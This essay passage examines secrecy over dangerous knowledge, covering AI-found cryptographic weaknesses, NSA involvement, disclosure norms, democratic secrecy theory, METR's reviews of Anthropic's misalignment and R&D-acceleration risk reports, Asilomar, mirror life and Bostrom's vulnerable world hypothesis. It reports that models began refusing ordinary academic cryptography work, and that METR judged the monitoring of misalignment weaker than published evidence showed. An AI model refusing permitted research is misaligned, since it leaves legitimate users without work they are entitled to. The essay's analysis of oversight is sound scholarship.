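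OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". In their joint statement, the companies were less deferential, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping the companies protect their technology and staff from foreign spies. The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) do not mention clearances, a first look or the pauses, so they leave the proposals unconfirmed. However, a halt of nearly two months at Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the agency's denial.

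Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls the measures a directive, which Reuters did not establish, but adds that the NSA's legal authority to impose them is unclear. The agency needed no such authority if it only made a request. A company that depends on the government for contracts and export permission may still find a request hard to refuse, and it has no order to challenge in court. The voluntary review of 1981 at least had published terms, so authors knew they could refuse.

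### Anthropic's ban on its customers

On 8 December Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* also announced a ban on other people using the company's models to develop new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography. The ban covers attacks on the mathematical problems on which that cryptography relies and on the new post-quantum standards. It applies even to the vetted security workers in the company's Cyber Verification Program.

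Anthropic expects the new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, and admits that they may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory. The percentage is small because hardly any customers are cryptographers. If one session in 10,000 involved cryptographic research, blocking 0.006% of all sessions could block up to 60% of those research sessions.

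Grubbs reports that models had begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers go without. He thinks some academics will eventually leave for Europe and others will join the AI laboratories, where their research will be secret.

His prediction may prove too pessimistic, since cryptographers made great progress without AI and can use other developers' models. But the ban shifts a decision from individual researchers to the model's owner. Davida could ignore the NSA's suggestions and publish what he had worked out himself. A researcher who now needs a frontier model to find a result must first persuade its owner to allow the work. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has suggested going further and reserving certain dangerous capabilities, including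 the ability to break encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

### Why a disclosure deadline does not settle the matter

Computer security researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker privately, then publish after a set time, a practice they call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days.

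The procedure can work even when many companies share a flaw. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found one in the system that converts website names into numerical addresses. Software makers prepared their patches in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked others not to speculate about the details until August. Somebody guessed them correctly within two weeks, but by then users could install a patch.

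An AI discovery in cryptography also followed this pattern. HAWK, a lattice-based system for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was a candidate for a future standard and had passed two rounds of expert review since 2022. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, its Claude Mythos Preview model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that made an attack faster. The attack was still very slow, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the release with them. HAWK was withdrawn within 17 hours of the public announcement.

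The finders of the weaknesses announced in December had no single maker to tell.

| | Flaw in one program | HAWK | Cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act on a warning | The maker | The authors | Everyone who sells or runs an affected system |
| How long a remedy takes | Usually days to months | Hours, since nobody depended on it | Months to years |
| Does the remedy protect earlier messages? | Often | There were none to protect | No, if an attacker has kept copies |
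| When the finder can safely publish the method | After most users have the patch | After the authors have checked it | No clear date |

With a 90-day deadline, the method would have become public while most of the world was still exposed, but without a deadline the companies and the government can keep it secret for as long as they like. One compromise would be to set a date for an independent review of whether to keep it secret, instead of a date for publication.

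Messages that an attacker has already copied make the problem worse. According to a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some data will become readable too soon if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break it. Suppose a hospital must protect its records for 20 years, needs three years to replace its encryption, and faces an attacker who can break the old system in ten. If the attacker copies a record sent today, it will be readable for the last ten of its 20 years, even if the hospital replaces its encryption later.

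Withholding the method can increase *z*, so it can protect old messages, which no patch can do. This is the best argument for the companies' silence about their methods. Its weakness is that the states most likely to have stored other people's messages are also among the most likely to find the method themselves.

### How long the secret might last

Some cryptographic secrets have lasted much longer than others. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and researchers at MIT found it independently about four years later. IBM's cryptographers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academic researchers did not publish it until 1990.

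AI probably shortens these periods. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other. This shows that a laboratory with a leading model can repeat such a discovery, though not that a laboratory with a less capable model can. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

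An example with invented dates shows how much a short lead helps. Suppose an American laboratory finds a weakness on 1 October and a foreign one finds it 90 days later, on 30 December. A company that replaces its encryption by the end of June, the latest date in Anthropic and OpenAI's plan, is exposed for six months. If the government had warned the company on 1 October instead of 2 December, the company, working at the same speed, would have been exposed for only four months. The warning did not need to include the method, so withholding the method does not justify delaying the warning.

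Pausing research needs a different justification from withholding a result. Officials' fear of theft is reasonable, because a thief gets the finding without waiting 90 days. But a pause shortens the laboratory's lead. If the laboratory stops for 60 days and its rival does not, a 90-day lead shrinks to 30. If it continues and has a one in five chance of losing its findings to a thief immediately, its average lead is 72 days. On these assumptions, a pause is better only if the chance of theft is above two in three, or if the laboratory uses the time to make theft much less likely.

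The value of continuing also depends on which systems the researchers are testing. The government has already told everyone to abandon the older ones, so another way to break them would add little to the warning. But organisations are moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA and need to know soon if those are weak too, and the HAWK attack showed that a model can find a flaw that years of expert review missed. The case for pausing attacks is therefore much stronger for the old cryptography than for the new, but Anthropic's ban on its customers covers both.

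### An agency that also breaks codes

The NSA's expertise is the main reason to involve it. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. It may also know which foreign governments are working on the same problem, something no company can know.

But the NSA also spies on foreign communications, and an unrepaired weakness is useful to it. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes two occasions when this interest damaged security. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly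 influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST later withdrew.

The NSA's record is mixed. When IBM designed the US encryption standard of the 1970s, the NSA helped make sure that the cipher resisted an attack IBM was keeping secret. But it also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break for anyone with enough computers. Its conduct in December 2026 also counts in its favour. It told the world to stop using the affected systems, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to exploit the new weaknesses.

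Giving the NSA the proposed first look would still be a serious risk. The agency could study a finding for months before the people who needed to repair their systems learned of it, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether it was being careful or using the finding to read someone's messages. The government would reduce this risk by giving the finding to NIST, or to an independent panel with security clearances, on the day the NSA received it. The NSA would then have to argue for a delay if it wanted one, since staying silent would no longer keep the finding from everyone else.

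Requiring security clearances would make it easier to appoint Americans than foreigners to such a panel, although the weaknesses affect everyone. Geo News notes that American AI companies employ foreign experts who might need exemptions to stay involved in the research. A British bank or an Indian hospital would then have to trust what an American intelligence agency told it about its own exposure.

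### What users cannot find out

People who run vulnerable software can usually find out which program is affected, how serious the flaw is and where to get the patch. The December announcements gave users of encryption one general instruction, to move to the new standards quickly. This is good advice for nearly everyone, and the NSA also issued specific guidelines, but an organisation with several systems still has to decide which to replace first.

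Suppose a small bank has two systems that use different kinds of cryptography, only one of which is weak, and its staff need six months to replace each. If they know which is weak, they can replace it first and are exposed for six months. If they have to guess, they have an even chance of replacing it last, so their average exposure is nine months. Users of systems that combine ML-KEM with an older algorithm have a similar problem. The combination is meant to keep messages safe if one algorithm fails, but users cannot judge how much protection remains without knowing whether the older algorithm is weak.

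Naming the kind of cryptography would also tell attackers where to look, but that justified withholding the name only while it stayed secret. Once newspapers had pointed to elliptic curves, official silence mostly disadvantaged defenders, who had to decide whether to believe the press. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the government's announcement, and its holders had to make the same judgement with their own money at stake. Soghoian told Democracy Now! that the government should be giving people much clearer information.

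Users also have to take on trust the companies' most important reassurance, that their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards. Everyone who follows the government's advice is relying on it. With the lattice papers, a panel of outside cryptographers had seen the evidence and signed its own assessment, but the joint statement of 5 December mentions no such panel. The companies could let a few independent specialists examine the method in confidence and publish only their conclusion. Users would then know whether the new systems share the weakness, without attackers learning how to exploit the old ones.

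## Who has the right to decide for everyone

Anyone who banks or sends messages online had a stake in the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, but two companies and one government decided how much to tell the public. Most people would agree that those who bear a serious risk should have some say in it. But voters deciding whether to publish the recipe for a vaccine-resistant virus would have to read the recipe or trust someone else's description of it.

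### Debating the rule instead of the secret

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that keeping a secret is not wrong in itself. Everyone needs some control over what others know about them, so private individuals do not normally have to justify their silence. But she argued that people who have power over others do have to justify their secrecy. They can use it to escape blame, and it damages their judgement because they stop hearing objections. By Bok's reasoning, a virologist who keeps a dangerous method private would need to justify that choice, even without holding any office, because it affects millions of strangers.

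Citizens need to know what their government does, but some policies they would support fail if everyone knows the details. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a secret can be legitimate if people have openly debated the policy of keeping it, which they can do without learning the secret. For example, a city can debate whether its police should drive unmarked cars without publishing the number plates. A parliament could likewise debate whether a panel may withhold methods of making viruses resist vaccines, before anyone has found one.

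This works only if people know that someone is keeping such secrets. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls a secret "deep" if outsiders do not even suspect it, and "shallow" if they know that something is being withheld. The Manhattan Project was a deep secret to most of the Congress that funded it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wartime spending, agreed not to investigate the project at the Secretary of War's request. The weak cryptography of 2026 was a shallow secret once the government had issued its warning, so people could at least demand to know more.

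An open debate can still settle very little. Congress passed the law on restricted data in public but left its scope unclear, and the law has now bound three generations who had no part in the debate. A legislature that approves a category of secrets also cannot know how many secrets it will cover or how much they will matter. It would have to review the rule every few years, with figures on how officials had used it.

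### Scientists, voters and juries

One answer is that scientists themselves should apply such rules. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists coordinate best by adjusting to one another's results, and that direction from outside would paralyse them. But his argument is about which problems scientists study, and it doesn't justify letting them decide what dangers people outside science should face.

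Sundaram defends self-government on broader grounds. She describes governance as everything that shapes a technology, including how scientists learn their profession and what responsibility they feel. People who think only of laws overlook these influences, but a careful student may prevent a hazard that no official would hear about. Still, Sundaram does not think risky work will lose support just because its harms become clear. That correction would come too late to prevent extinction, and no insurer could pay out afterwards.

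The political scientist Robert Dahl made the case for elected government in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He called rule by people who supposedly know best "guardianship". He argued that weapons experts know what a bomb can do, but know no better than anyone else how much risk a society ought to accept, or for what purpose. Dahl also recognised that most voters knew little about nuclear strategy, and he proposed giving some randomly chosen citizens the time and advice to study a question on behalf of the rest.

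Such a citizens' panel would be better suited to setting the rules for withholding information than to seeing the information itself. If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking a dangerous method, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% with 100 members and about 11% with 12, but a panel of 12 could easily leave out the people most exposed to the harm. The full panel could instead use invented examples to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a few specialists could then apply its answer to real cases.

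### What an outside reviewer can find

A company or government can also let an outsider read the secret and report on it. Anthropic does this with its risk reports, in which it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It removes some passages before publishing the reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions instead of publishing everything itself.

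Part of the August 2026 report concerned misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report and examined this estimate for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

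METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which ordinary readers could not have discovered. If METR is right, the cuts gave the public too favourable a picture, whatever the reason for them.

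Readers cannot see those examples, so they do not know how serious the examples were or whether another reviewer would have drawn the same conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report and could not compare it with Anthropic's records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and METR states that its conclusions did not change.

Another METR team had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, people may have little time to notice and correct a dangerous model. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast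 as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table lists the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are but cannot reproduce the reasoning.

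The private risk report was also less reassuring than the public one about how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account, notes that the public version described AI as speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that the company might plausibly have passed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

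*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the critic Gyges (2026), answers no, because METR has too few staff, some of them are friends with people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR disclosed that one member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR's published criticisms suggest that it has not simply sided with the company. In May, for example, METR (2026) caught Anthropic counting a missing survey answer as a "no". But because METR reviews Anthropic by invitation, it can examine only what the company allows.

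In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible along with their verdicts. Outside scientists could then form their own views, rival companies could copy safety methods that work, and everyone could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but a company's redactions left the November assessment far from this ideal.

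On 27 November a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could "accelerate other AI developers". She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chairman, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne pointed out that a reason not to publish information does not justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risk.

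Byrne's distinction is sound, although every extra reader makes a leak more likely. The harder problem is that Anthropic could be withholding information for safety or for profit. If faster AI development is dangerous, a technique that speeds it up is an information hazard, but it is also a trade secret. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason contributed, and Anthropic decides what to cut.

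### Conditions for keeping something from everyone

People who did not know whether they would be the discoverer, a rival or a patient waiting for a cure might still agree to let someone keep dangerous methods secret, but they would want terms that prevented abuse. Bok's concern about unaccountable power and Thompson's demand for open debate suggest six terms: public rules, a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome, written reasons, a right of appeal, an expiry date, and disclosure afterwards.

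Public rules about what to withhold can reveal the secret they are meant to protect. If Breit's committee had announced in 1940 that journals must hold back papers on uranium, Germany would have learned where to look. A general rule covering any physics with a possible military use would have revealed much less, particularly if journals had adopted it before anyone discovered fission. Rules therefore need to be broad and in place before they are needed. Broad rules are also easier to abuse, which makes the other conditions more important.

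In AI, it is hard to find a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome. Anthropic and its rivals employ the people who best understand whether a technical detail would help those rivals. Government officials are not automatically neutral either. The NSA, for example, has an interest in reading foreign messages. Anthropic could propose redactions and explain them in confidence to a neutral panel, which would make the final decision.

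Written reasons can also reveal too much, as a note about fission neutrons would have done in 1939. The decision-maker can write a full version for whoever reviews the decision and a short one for the public. American courts require something similar in freedom of information cases, where an agency has to list the documents it withholds and justify each omission. METR's table of missing evidence is a rough equivalent, though it does not justify each omission.

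A right to appeal usually helps only people who know about the secret, such as an inventor who wants to publish. Patients who might benefit from the invention never learn that there is a decision to appeal. British immigration courts face a similar problem when the evidence against a person is secret. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, can see the evidence and argue for that person but normally may not discuss it with them. A panel on hazardous research could have a permanent advocate for disclosure, who would argue against secrecy in every case. Somebody should also be able to appeal a decision to publish, because publication can't be reversed.

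An expiry date suits secrets that lose their value. A technique that gives an AI company a year's lead will soon be common knowledge, so Anthropic could promise to release the redacted evidence after, say, 18 months. But a method of making a pandemic virus may be just as dangerous in 50 years. The holder's authority to keep such a secret should expire on a set date unless different people review the case and agree to renew it.

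Later disclosure is the condition officials have most reason to avoid. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memorandum directed staff to keep secret any documents about experiments on humans that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Doctors had injected patients with plutonium without properly informing them. A presidential committee established in 1994 brought the memorandum to wide attention. None of this information would have helped anyone build a bomb. When a method has to stay secret, the government can still reveal who withheld it, why, and whether the danger was real. Staff who discover that misconduct is being kept secret also need a way to report it before then.

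An emergency may leave no time for any of this. One official could then order a short hold, perhaps 30 days, but would have to satisfy all the conditions to extend it.

### Rivalry between states

A country that met every condition would still bind only its own laboratories, so any one government could still go ahead, whatever the others decided. Rivalry makes this worse, because a government may approve a project it thinks is too dangerous if it expects a competitor to do the same.

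An agreement can remove that reason only if each side can check that the others are complying. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors. Diplomats later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose its companies' secrets and those of its biodefence programme. Governments justified secrecy as protection, but it prevented them from checking on one another, much as Bohr had warned.

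Inspectors can sometimes check compliance with a treaty without seeing everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment or papers during some inspections, provided it makes reasonable efforts to demonstrate compliance in another way. Similar inspections may be possible for AI, since the largest models need data centres that are hard to hide. But a treaty that limited research on a particular technique would be much harder to check, because researchers could work on it with ordinary computers or keep it in their heads.

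Governments have only begun to discuss this for AI. In December 2026, a Foreign Office minister told MPs that the prime minister wanted international agreement on four "guardrails" and would put AI safety at the top of the agenda during Britain's presidency of the G20 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) shows MPs still asking whether companies should decide when a model needs independent testing. A government that leaves that decision to companies can promise other countries little about testing.

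### Asilomar and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes tried to settle the question before anyone could do the dangerous work. In 1974, biologists paused recombinant DNA research before anyone had come to harm, and as Sundaram recounts, the chance of direct harm seemed remote.

The 1975 conference at Asilomar then matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment and advised against attempting the most dangerous ones for the time being. Its recommendations became the basis of regulation in the United States and much of the world. The scientists achieved this quickly by keeping the question narrow. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that they had defined it as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". They left out biological weapons, gene therapy and the purposes of the research. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the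 Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to make germs more dangerous through genetic engineering.

The public was also missing, though one city soon showed that ordinary residents could take part. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board made up mostly of residents with no training in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards, and the council wrote the recommendation into law in 1977. The board could hear all the evidence in public, which a panel on a secret virus could not do.

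The warning about mirror life came earlier in the technology's development. Many molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that it might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. It could then spread widely and cause fatal infections in many species. This comes closer to existential-scale harm than almost anything else in biology. The scientists thought nobody could make such an organism for at least ten years.

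Some of the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had hoped to create them before studying the dangers. They recommended that nobody do so unless strong new evidence showed that the organisms would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. They published because they wanted other scientists, governments and the public to test the argument and agree on limits while there was still time. Their warning was an attention hazard, meaning that it could draw notice to a dangerous idea. But chemists had discussed mirror life openly for years, and without a warning, well-meaning researchers would have continued their work. An attacker could do little with the warning in the meantime.

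In 2025 scientists debated whether to create mirror cells, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary and at conferences in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating them. None of this legally binds laboratories. Researchers also disagree about where to stop, because mirror-image molecules are useful. Some could become drugs that the body breaks down slowly. A mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery would make such drugs easier to produce, but it would also bring researchers closer to creating a mirror bacterium.

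"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" avoided two of Asilomar's weaknesses by discussing deliberate misuse and inviting people outside the field to respond. The task was also easier, because hardly anyone would lose money or prestige by giving up mirror bacteria. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, soon became the basis of an industry, and American officials relaxed the rules for it within a few years. Under a similar agreement on advanced AI, companies and governments would have to give up something they already value highly.

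### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Voluntary restraint fails if a single person can cause the catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one so far mainly by luck. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Once the method was known, nobody could have withdrawn it, and a few murderous people in each country could have destroyed its cities.

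Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop people from doing things nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Withholding information can delay a technology that would devastate civilisation, but to prevent it, every laboratory would have to withhold the information indefinitely. Persuading people to be less destructive would have to work on almost everyone.

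Bostrom therefore considers two more drastic remedies. If individuals could use the technology, governments would need extremely effective preventive policing. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to check. If the danger came from states, the world would need an authority able to overrule them. Bertrand Russell had reached a similar conclusion after the invention of nuclear weapons. According to Sundaram, he wanted a world government with a monopoly on military force, and expected greater equality and individual freedom to depend on it.

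Bostrom does not recommend building such a system now and concedes that it may not be desirable overall. A government that could watch everyone could also crush any opposition. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make tyranny more durable, because its subjects would have no freer country to flee to or compare with their own. If such a regime lasted indefinitely, it would itself be an existential-scale harm. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of a black ball ending civilisation this century from 10% to 2%. It would then reduce the total danger only if it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by less than eight percentage points. Nobody has reliable estimates of how much surveillance would change either risk.

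A standby system, which officials would switch on only when a black ball appeared, would carry some of the same danger, since a future dictator could also switch it on. It might also spread the knowledge it was meant to contain, because officers would need to know something about a secret method to recognise preparations for it, and watching billions of people would require many officers.

Sundaram objects that people too readily assume science must be either left alone or controlled from above. She points out that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries have discussed weapons since 1957, grew out of Russell's own campaign but had no strong central authority. Such networks can build trust between governments, but they could not stop a lone attacker armed with Bostrom's easy bomb. Every known way of killing on that scale still requires something scarcer than information,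 and governments can monitor DNA orders, enriched uranium and the largest collections of AI chips without watching everyone. The case for total surveillance becomes strong only if a technology appears that requires nothing so scarce, and by then it might be too late to build the system.
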